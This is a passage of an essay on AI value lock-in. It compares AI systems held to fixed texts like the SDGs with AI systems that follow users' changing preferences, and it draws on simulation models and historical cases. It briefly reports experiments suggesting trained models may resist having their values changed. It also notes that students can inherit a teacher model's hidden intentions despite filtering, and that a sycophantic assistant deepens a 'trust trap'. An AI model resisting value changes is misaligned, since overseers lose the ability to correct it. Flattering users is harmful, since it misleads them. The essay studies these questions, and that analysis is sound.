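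On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions started in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended close to 0.9 after 200 rounds. The result held across eight runs. But the simulated people received no new facts about the topic, and the same language model simulated all of them, so they may have been much easier to persuade than a real population.

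Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. In their main analysis, they use the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and score how widely users' concepts are spread over the tree, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

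Diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4, but on the main measure it rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, they found a significant downward bend at all three switches they could study. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version contributed to it.

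They then followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how much each person's diversity fell with each switch, allowing for time, language and other differences. To put these estimates on a common scale, the table divides each one by the standard deviation of the variation the regression left unexplained. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if switches made no difference.

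| Measure of diversity | Fall per switch, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over the tree, all concepts | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Spread over the tree, without automated messages | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Spread over the tree, moral and political concepts (main measure) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree, moral and political concepts | Almost zero | 0.98 |
| Variety of topics | 0.14 | 0.035 |
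| Difference between conversations | 0.14 | 0.030 |

All six estimates are in the same direction, but they are small, and only the last two are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Neither would be significant after correcting for six tests. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as "partially supporting" the hypothesis, and they aren't sure why diversity drops when a new version arrives. A new model might, for example, attract people with a narrower range of tasks.

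A fall in the diversity of concepts also isn't the same as lock-in, because users could discuss fewer topics without agreeing about them or becoming more confident. To test the hypothesis properly, a chatbot company could randomly assign users to a model trained on recent conversations or one that wasn't, and ask both groups about their beliefs over several years.

### Replacement, competition and law

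AI companies often replace their main models within months, and OpenAI says it has substantially changed the Model Spec, its guidelines for models, in response to public feedback, greater model capabilities and what it learned about users' needs. Treaties with a few dozen parties are rarely revisited that much.

Competition between developers also makes lock-in less likely. If one developer kept training its models to follow the SDGs after 2030, a ministry could buy from another. Developers haven't settled on a common text. According to the legal publication Lawfare, there is no default way to write an AI constitution, and Anthropic's reads quite differently from OpenAI's. Anthropic's explains what honesty is and why it matters, while another company might simply tell the model to be honest.

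Governments can force unwilling developers to make changes. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it within a month, after adding privacy controls. That was a much narrower change than replacing a model's aims, but no treaty amendment happens that fast. Legislation can also make change harder. If a parliament required AI in public services to follow the SDGs, no developer could supply those services with a system with better aims until the parliament changed the law.

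These facts show that AI hasn't locked in a policy framework so far. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because the argument for lock-in assumes a dominant institution, which could forbid competition and control the legislature. They also don't show that each new model starts afresh.

### What a new model inherits

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, published in May 2026, argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more capable ones. One reason is that developers train new models on the output of old ones. They usually select output, such as working code, because it solves a problem, but it may also carry the old model's attitudes.

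Filtering a teacher model's answers may not stop a student model trained on them from picking up the teacher's values. In experiments that the essay cites, a student picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had deleted every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student picked up its teacher's preference for something even though a language model told what to look for had screened the answers. Deleting every answer that praised economic growth might therefore not be enough to get rid of the 2027 system's enthusiasm for it.

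The essay explains this with Anthropic's "persona selection model", which treats a language model as playing a character whose traits largely determine how it behaves. Training a new model on an old model's answers teaches it to be the sort of character who would give those answers. New models can also learn how to behave from what people write online about AI, though later training removes most of that effect.

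Experiments also suggest that a trained model may sometimes resist having its values changed.

People also make a model's principles harder to change. A company that rewrites them has to consult its lawyers, engineers and managers again, and it risks introducing faults into a text that it has already tested on billions of conversations. Users get attached to a model's manner, which is one reason OpenAI had trouble retiring GPT-4o. Other companies write software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Once the public expects a behaviour, such as political impartiality, any departure from it looks suspicious. Such expectations are often useful, because they would help people notice if a government demanded a model that favoured the ruling party.

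None of this shows how much a new model inherits. Forethought expects specific, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change, because developers can train against them. It expects general attitudes to be harder to change.

How long a framework's influence lasts depends heavily on how much each model inherits from the previous one. If each model gets 80% of its attitude to economic growth from the previous model and 20% from new material, only 11% of the original influence is left after ten generations. At six months per model, that takes five years, far less time than governments took to replace Convention 107. But if each model inherits 98%, 82% is left after ten generations. The new material may also be less independent than it looks, because the people who wrote it may have used the old models.

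Rapid progress could make it more dangerous for new models to inherit old principles. Forethought imagines a few months in which AI systems design their own successors and double in intelligence every week. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make, so they might keep the previous model's principles simply because that seemed safe. A text written for a chatbot would then govern something far more powerful. In *What should go in a model spec?*, Forethought likewise expects more intelligent models to use the kind of principles that developers write now.

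Developers can prepare for a change before they need it. Forethought suggests writing alternative principles, creating training data and tests for them, and trying them on models inside the company. For a system based on the SDGs, a developer could start drafting a successor in 2029 and have most of the engineering ready in case governments agree on a new text at the end of 2030.

### Which premises apply to the SDGs

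Most of the argument for deliberate lock-in applies wherever the values came from. An AGI could preserve a list of goals, the preferences of a particular group, or a procedure for learning from moral change, and inheritance between models affects any target. The argument's other premises depend on the kind of target.

| Premise | Target taken from the SDGs | Target that follows or learns from people |
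|---|---|---|
| AGI could preserve it exactly | Yes, including its end date | Yes, including the method of updating it |
| Major powers would agree to enforce it | Agreement on the text exists, but no longer includes the United States | They would have to agree on whose values count and how to learn them |
| The AI learns from people it has influenced | Not while the text stays fixed | Yes |
| People trust the AI too much | Possible | Possible |
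| New models inherit the old values | Yes | Yes, unless new evidence about people outweighs them |

The feedback loop is a greater danger with an AI that follows people's preferences than with one that follows the SDGs. In Qiu and colleagues' model, an AI with a fixed view doesn't learn from people, so λ₁ is zero and the loop can't start. If the AI kept repeating a mistaken view with the same confidence, it would slow people's learning, but their own evidence would eventually outweigh it.

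An agreed text is more likely than a set of preferences to be enforced in a way that leads to lock-in. Governments that wanted an AI to enforce a bargain between them would need to specify its terms, and a document they had already negotiated would be an obvious place to start. They would probably choose a treaty with clear duties over the SDGs, whose targets are vague and not legally binding.

The SDGs' end date could protect against permanent enforcement. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that an institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it or the values themselves implied that it should stop. An AI that preserved the SDGs perfectly would also preserve their 2030 deadline, so it would have no instruction to enforce them in 2031. That protection disappears if developers remove the deadlines to keep the system useful, or tell the AI to pursue the aims behind the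 targets. A developer who used an undated text, such as the Universal Declaration, would have to add an end date to get the same protection.

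## Whether a fixed framework or drifting preferences hold back moral progress more

An end date on a policy framework is a safeguard only if the framework's replacement is better. If people's values have got worse in the meantime, the framework expires just when they need its protection. Whether an AI should be held to a fixed text or follow people's preferences therefore depends partly on whether those preferences are getting better or worse.

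If moral views improve, a fixed framework that was right when governments signed it falls further behind every year until they revise it. An AI that follows people's preferences keeps up with such improvements, but it also follows changes for the worse. It picks up noise in people's answers too, which can change within a fortnight.

### A toy calculation

Some invented numbers give a feel for the trade-off. Suppose the weight an AI ought to give hens' welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.01 a year as evidence about what hens feel accumulates. Governments revise their text every P years and get the weight exactly right each time. The text's error climbs from zero just after one revision to 0.01P just before the next. Its root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily, is

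0.01P / √3

For a text revised every 15 years, the period the SDGs cover, this comes to 0.087. For one revised every 30 years, it is 0.173. If an AI that follows people's preferences were always out by 0.1, it would do worse than the 15-year text and better than the 30-year one. The two approaches would be equally far out if the text were revised about every 17 years.

Real revisions aren't exactly right, and it matters how they go wrong.

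| Each revision | Text's error if revised every 15 years | Interval at which the text and the AI are level |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly right | 0.087 | 17 years |
| Is out by 0.05, at random in either direction | 0.100 | 15 years |
| Is already five years behind | 0.132 | 9 years |
| Closes half the gap | 0.229 | 6.5 years |

Random mistakes do little harm here, but being consistently behind does a lot. If delegates always wrote down the right answer of ten years earlier, the text could never do better than the AI, even if they met every year. Past agreed texts took 32 to 84 years to correct, which would mean errors of 0.18 to 0.48 on this scale, although those were some of the worst texts.

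The AI's error of 0.1 is a guess, since nobody can measure the error without first knowing the right answer. The result is sensitive to this guess. If the error were 0.05, governments would have to revise the text about every nine years to keep up with the AI, but if it were 0.2, they could wait 35 years.

The calculation also assumes that the AI stays within 0.1 of the right weight. Suppose instead that the right weight stays the same, but a long food shortage lowers the weight people give hens by 0.01 a year. After 15 years, even an AI that follows opinion perfectly is off by 0.15, and one that extrapolates trends, as in ProgressGym, may be off by more. A text that was right at the start is still right, but if governments revise it in year 15 and share the public's view, its error jumps from zero to 0.15.

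### An assistant that pulls its user back

So far the AI has been a bystander, but an assistant that people consult every day may affect what they value. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of how this could slow moral change. It builds on their rule for an assistant that keeps track of its user, in which V is what she values, M is the assistant's model of her values, and λ is how fast the assistant learns. The model adds E, the set of values that would serve her best in society as it currently is, and two more rates:

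- α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards M.
- w is how fast she learns from the world around her.

Leaving out her friends' influence and random fluctuations, the equations are

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

M is an average of what she used to value, so it pulls her towards her own past. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this usage is unusual and that α can be read as a type of influence.

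Suppose E moves steadily in one direction at speed v. In the long run the user and the assistant also move at speed v, each some distance behind. For the assistant to keep up this speed, the second equation requires V − M = v/λ. Substituting that into the first equation gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), so the user's lag is

E − V = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The table gives the lags at the model's default settings of λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. Its last column, derived from the same equations, shows how long users eventually take to halve their remaining distance from E after a sudden change.

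| AI influence (α) | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Steps to halve the distance after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 89 |

In the model, an assistant with an influence of 0.1 doubles its user's lag, and one with an influence of 0.5 multiplies it by six. The user would have trouble noticing, because the assistant is always just 0.02 behind her, however strong its influence. The chance that she uses it is exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between her values and its model of them, so at a distance of 0.02 the chance is 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because she judges the assistant by how well it matches her, and both may be out of date. A sycophantic assistant would make the trap harder to escape. If it hid 90% of the penalty for a mismatch, it could be about three times as far from her before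 she halved her use.

The doubling depends on E always moving in the same direction. In most of the simulations E moves at random, so people spend less time behind because E often comes back towards them. With random steps of the same size and no other influences, the equations give a typical lag of about 0.0063 without AI and 0.0085 with α at 0.1, so the AI increases the lag by about a third instead of doubling it. An assistant of this kind therefore does the most damage to long, steady movements, such as the extension of rights to more people, and much less to changes of fashion.

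### What the assistant cannot do in the model

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, when E drifts steadily, total error rises with every increase in α, so the best assistant has no influence on its user. The result depends on their assistant knowing only what its user used to value, which means it can never tell her anything new. A real assistant might explain what a hen can feel or show her the strongest argument against her view. If the assistant doubled the speed at which she learned, w would be 0.1, and with α at 0.1 her lag would be 0.04, the same as without any AI.

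The opposite could also happen. In one extension of the model, the user learns about the world partly from her assistant, which bases what it tells her on its model of her. If half of what she learns comes this way, her lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. An assistant that summarised the news in terms she already agreed with might have this effect.

The model also leaves out births and deaths, so younger people never replace older ones. It assumes that everyone has an assistant and that all the assistants work the same way. Values change by smooth pulls, so nobody hears an argument and moves in the other direction. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, and the model's steps don't correspond to any number of months or years. The model is most useful for showing which features of an AI make the lag better or worse.

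### Sudden changes

The simulations pair each of 1,000 users with an AI assistant and represent users' values along 60 dimensions. In one test, E jumps by 0.8 to represent a shock such as a war or a new technology. Recovery time is how long users take to regain 90% of their earlier wellbeing. Recovery took longer as the assistants' influence on users (α) increased, and was slowest when α was above 0.25 and the rate at which assistants learned from users (λ) was below 0.1. Faster learning by the assistants removed much of the delay.

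A harsher test moved E by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. People whose assistants had a weak influence on them (α = 0.1) fell far behind the new norms but recovered quickly. Those whose assistants had a strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new norms and kept using their assistants heavily.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this second group as trapped, but judging by their own mathematics, it was only recovering slowly. They prove that any disturbance eventually dies away as long as the assistants keep learning. At α = 0.5 the distance takes about 89 steps to halve, and the run had only 120 steps left after the jump.

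Under their remedy, adaptive alignment, the assistant loosens its hold when its user is far from E and tightens it again once she has caught up. In a simulated jump, this freed a user who had stayed stuck when α was constant at 0.8. If the assistant still learned slowly, loosening the hold wasn't enough, because the assistant kept its old picture of her and later pulled her back. Adaptive alignment worked better when the assistant also learned faster during the change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such quick adjustments could make people's values oscillate.

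The more serious difficulty is that the assistant has to know how far its user is from E. The paper acknowledges that a real system would need some substitute for measuring this distance. A developer who could measure it directly would already know which values the assistant should move towards, and would have little need to infer them from the user.

### An AI that never updates

An assistant that keeps learning from its user holds her back by a fixed amount, but the amount isn't fixed for an AI tied to an unrevised text. Tomašev and colleagues don't solve this second case for a drifting E, but the result follows from their equations if λ is zero and M never changes.

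Suppose the user, the AI and E all start at the same point. The AI now pulls her towards a point that stands still, and the pull grows as she moves away. In the long run her speed is

v × w / (α + w)

With w at 0.05 and α at 0.1, that is one-third of the speed of E, so the gap grows without limit at two-thirds of the speed of E. After just under 60 steps, the gap exceeds 0.08, the permanent lag with an equally influential assistant that keeps learning. By about step 180, it exceeds 0.24, the lag with a learning assistant five times as influential.

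These figures assume that people keep listening to the AI however far they have moved from it, which is unlikely. If the AI's influence depended on how much people used it, the same rule that keeps them in the trust trap would help them here, because their distance from the AI keeps growing. Once that distance reached 0.37, they would use the AI half as often. Consumers might stop using it sooner, but people who deal with an AI because a ministry has installed it can't stop, and they are the ones a policy framework would mostly affect.

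Most commercial models are a mixture, since they learn from users but also follow principles their developer has written. An appendix to the DeepMind paper represents these principles as a fixed point C, which pulls the assistant's model towards it at a rate c:

rate of change of M = λ(V − M) + c(C − M)

The appendix solves this only for a fixed E. The assistant then settles between its user and C, and pulls her towards C with a strength of αc/(λ + c). If c equals λ, that is half the pull of an AI that follows C alone. Tomašev and colleagues say that such principles would pull everyone towards the same point without slowing anyone's adaptation. If E moves, however, the equations imply that the principles do slow people down. With α and c both at 0.1, people move at half the speed of E, so even with an equal mixture of text and preferences, the gap again grows without limit unless someone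 revises the text.

Revision changes this, because moving C towards E moves people too. The outcome depends on how far C falls behind before somebody moves it, as in the toy calculation.

A fixed text may also do harm by pulling everyone toward the same values, even when E doesn't change. Suppose two communities would do best with values of +1 and −1, and the developer's principles are at 0. With the same settings and no contact between the communities, their members end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Moral movements often start with a small group whose views seem extreme, such as the Quakers who opposed slavery in the 1750s. An AI that moved such people halfway to the centre might delay a change that later generations would have welcomed.

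Following preferences doesn't reliably prevent this. In another extension, two people who never meet have assistants that learn from each other's output. If the assistants learn from each other faster than from their users, their models converge and stop matching either person. The effect of outdated assistants also depends on who uses them. When 10% of people have one, the population follows E about 10% less well if contacts are random, but much less well if those people are the best connected. So an outdated text in the systems used by officials and journalists could do more harm than the same text in a million private assistants.

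### When institutions listen to people

Institutions usually respond to what people value, so people who are held back may in turn hold back their institutions. Tomašev and colleagues add this by letting E move partly under outside pressure, such as new technology, and partly towards the average of people's values. They write κ for how strongly institutions respond to people. The long-run speed of change is then

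v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

Even without AI, if κ is 0.05, the same as w, society changes at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third when α is 0.1 and to a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because slow people and slow institutions delay each other.

If the AI never updates, change stops altogether. In the equations, with the same settings and α at 0.1, society's norms settle 0.06 away from the AI's values, and people's own values settle 0.02 away. Outside pressure continues, but the pull back towards the old values eventually balances it. This standstill requires an influential AI, a text nobody revises, and institutions that respond to the public, which is normally a good thing.

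### Whether society is worth following

All these results count lag as a loss because the model treats E as the right values to hold. But E is only the set of values that society currently rewards most. The model would score an official in Germany after 1933 as well adapted if he adopted the government's view of Jews, because doing so would have made his career easier.

Tomašev and colleagues list this problem among their model's limits. They say that they are not making an ethical prescription and that resisting society can be a moral duty. They write that if a society began to erode human rights, a strong attachment to earlier values might protect people.

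Their equations show how much protection each kind of AI would give. Suppose norms change suddenly, with α at 0.1 and the other settings as before. The table shows how far users have moved from the old norms to the new ones.

| | After 30 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| AI that follows its user | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| AI that never updates | 33% | 33% | 33% |

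The bottom row describes stagnation if the new norms are better and resistance if they are worse. An AI that follows its user only delays the change, though the delay could be worthwhile if the bad norms collapse within a few years. Adaptive alignment would give up even that delay, because it requires the assistant to stop following the user whenever the user is far from society's norms, whether those norms have improved or become much worse.

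### A treaty that held for fifteen years

Something like the bottom row happened in Upper Silesia, an industrial region that Germany and Poland divided after the First World War. In 1922, the two countries signed a convention guaranteeing equal treatment to minorities on both sides of the new border for 15 years (Erpelding, 2017, *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia*). The partition concerned Germans and Poles, but after 1933 the people on the German side who most needed the convention were Jews. The census of June 1933 counted 9,228 of them in the region (Karch, 2013, *A Jewish "Nature Preserve"*).

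On 30 April 1933, three months after Hitler became chancellor, a department store in German Upper Silesia dismissed a Jewish employee, Franz Bernheim. He petitioned the Council of the League of Nations under the convention. Germany argued that he did not belong to a protected minority, but a committee of jurists rejected the argument. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, Germany announced that September that it had cancelled its anti-Jewish laws in the region.

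Felix Calonder, a former Swiss president who headed the commission supervising the convention, settled Bernheim's case and took up 47 other dismissals of Jews. In 16 of these, the person got the job back, 23 ended in settlements, and eight remained unresolved. In August 1934, the head of German Upper Silesia proclaimed that provisions against "non-Aryans," including any in future laws, would not be valid there. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which among other things restricted whom Jewish households could employ, did not apply there either. Officials confirmed that "Aryan" women could keep their jobs with Jewish families, according to a November 1935 JTA news report, *Nuremberg Laws Not to Be Applied in Upper Silesia*. As late as October 1936, Karch writes, a Jewish man from Breslau moved to the region to study medicine and, when officials turned him down, appealed because international law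 was on his side.

The protection was far from complete. JTA's *Nazis Seeking to Drive Jewish Judges, Lawyers from Upper Silesia* reported charges that Berlin was pressing Jewish judges and lawyers to resign "voluntarily", which would have bypassed the convention without breaking it. Erpelding notes that the authorities were often reluctant to enforce the guarantees, but that Jews suffered markedly less social exclusion in Upper Silesia than in the rest of Germany.

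The convention expired on 15 July 1937. Calonder's commission closed the same day, and Germany's anti-Jewish laws took effect in the region.

If the province's officials had used an AI adviser in 1935 that followed current policy or the preferences of the people in charge, it would have recommended dismissing Jewish doctors. An adviser that followed the 1922 text would have told the officials to reinstate them, until that text expired in the summer of 1937. The SDGs' expiry date is a chance to correct mistakes, but the expiry of the 1922 text ended the only protection that worked. A longer term might not have helped for long, since Germany invaded Poland in 1939 and would hardly have kept honouring a treaty with it.

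The convention's wording alone doesn't explain why Upper Silesia differed from the rest of Germany, where the 1919 constitution also guaranteed all Germans equality before the law. The Nazis never formally repealed the constitution, but its guarantee protected almost nobody because the government controlled the courts and police that should have enforced it. In Upper Silesia, a victim could complain to a foreigner whom the German government couldn't dismiss. Germany also relied on the convention to protect German speakers on the Polish side, which presumably gave it a reason to comply.

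### Torture after 1999

Opinion on torture has also moved backwards while the treaties stayed the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked people in 1999 and again in 2016 whether soldiers may torture a captured enemy to obtain important military information. In the ICRC's *People on War* (2016), the share answering no fell from 66% to 48%, and the share answering yes rose from 28% to 36%. The rest did not know or would not answer.

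The two surveys covered different sets of countries, since South Sudan took part in 2016 and did not exist in 1999. But opinion also changed within the United States. The World Economic Forum's *America is more accepting of torture than most other countries* (2016) reports that 65% of people there rejected such torture in 1999. By 2016, 46% accepted it, so at most 54% still rejected it.

An AI that updated its values from surveys like these would have become more willing to help an interrogator between 1999 and 2016, while one held to the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, would not have changed. The convention also influenced some people's opinions. When interviewers told people who accepted torture that their own country had ratified a ban, 37% said this changed their view, though some may have said so to please the interviewer. Another 44% still thought torture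 was sometimes acceptable, and 15% thought it always was.

Yet the ban did not stop torture. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States remained a party to the Convention, but its government's lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use methods such as waterboarding. Sikkink and Schmidt found in *Breaking the Ban* that American policy had no impact on human rights trends worldwide but did influence states that helped carry it out, especially those with weak domestic legal systems.

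In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) compared countries that ban torture in their constitutions with countries that don't. Their method was meant to account for the fact that countries choose whether to adopt a ban. They found no evidence that the bans had meaningfully reduced torture. In a shorter article of the same title for general readers, they acknowledge that the data are flawed and that bans may need more time to work.

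This evidence may understate the effect a fixed text would have on an AI. Officials can ignore a ban their government has signed, but an AI trained on the ban might refuse to help them break it. Torturers depend on doctors, clerks and guards, and an AI in one of those roles might be harder to intimidate. But the American lawyers reinterpreted the text rather than ignoring it, and whoever writes an AI's instructions could do the same.

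### When each approach does better

Buchanan and Powell's argument in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* gives a reason to expect more reversals like these. They argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when life is safe, and that these gains can erode if harsh conditions return or enough people believe they have. If so, preferences are least reliable when people are frightened, and a demagogue can frighten people even when they are safe. A text written in calmer times would then be most valuable in a crisis. However, frightened people also elect the governments that revise texts, so a rule postponing revisions during an emergency might do more good than giving each text a longer term.

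In the same book, Buchanan and Powell are also wary of any account that settles in advance what moral progress consists of, because people can be wrong about what morality requires. This is a reason for caution about fixed texts.

How often values must get worse before a fixed text is the better choice depends on how much worse a decline is than a missed improvement. In the DeepMind model with α at 0.1, an AI that never updates blocks two-thirds of any large change, good or bad. Let p be the chance that the next such change is for the worse, and suppose a bad change does k times as much harm as an equally large good change does good. Blocking both kinds is then worthwhile if

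p > 1 / (1 + k)

If good and bad changes matter equally, a fixed framework does better than drifting preferences only when more than half of the changes it blocks would be bad. If a bad change matters four times as much as a good one, the threshold falls to one in five. Someone can therefore favour a fixed framework without thinking that morality is in decline, because they think decline is especially harmful or hard to reverse. It was irreversible for the people whom governments killed or sterilised before opinion recovered. But blocking an improvement can be just as irreversible for people who die before it comes, such as those who died in slavery before abolition.

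It is hard to estimate p from history, because people judge past changes by the values those changes left them with. Someone living under a regime that had won would probably also see the past as steady improvement.

The balance is easier to judge for particular provisions than for a whole value target. With a ban on torture, the danger is mostly backsliding. It is hard to think of a moral discovery that would show the ban to have been a mistake, so little is lost by holding an AI to it for decades. A fixed list of who counts morally is more likely to hold back progress, because many of the changes that people now regard as the greatest improvements brought in someone whom an earlier text had left out, and such a list would have delayed them. Aims such as economic growth or full employment depend on facts that change within a few years. The toy calculation is a reasonable guide for these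 aims, and under it the text does better only if revisions are frequent and up to date.

Bans can be mistaken as well. The 1948 convention barred women from most night work in industry, which its supporters saw as a protection. A woman who wanted the higher night wage in 1970 would have been better served by an AI that followed her preferences than by one that upheld the convention. She was one of the people the convention was supposed to protect and could have said she didn't want it, whereas a prisoner about to be tortured would not ask anyone to lift the ban on torture. Before fixing a prohibition in an AI, a developer could ask the people it protects whether they want it, and ask again at every revision.
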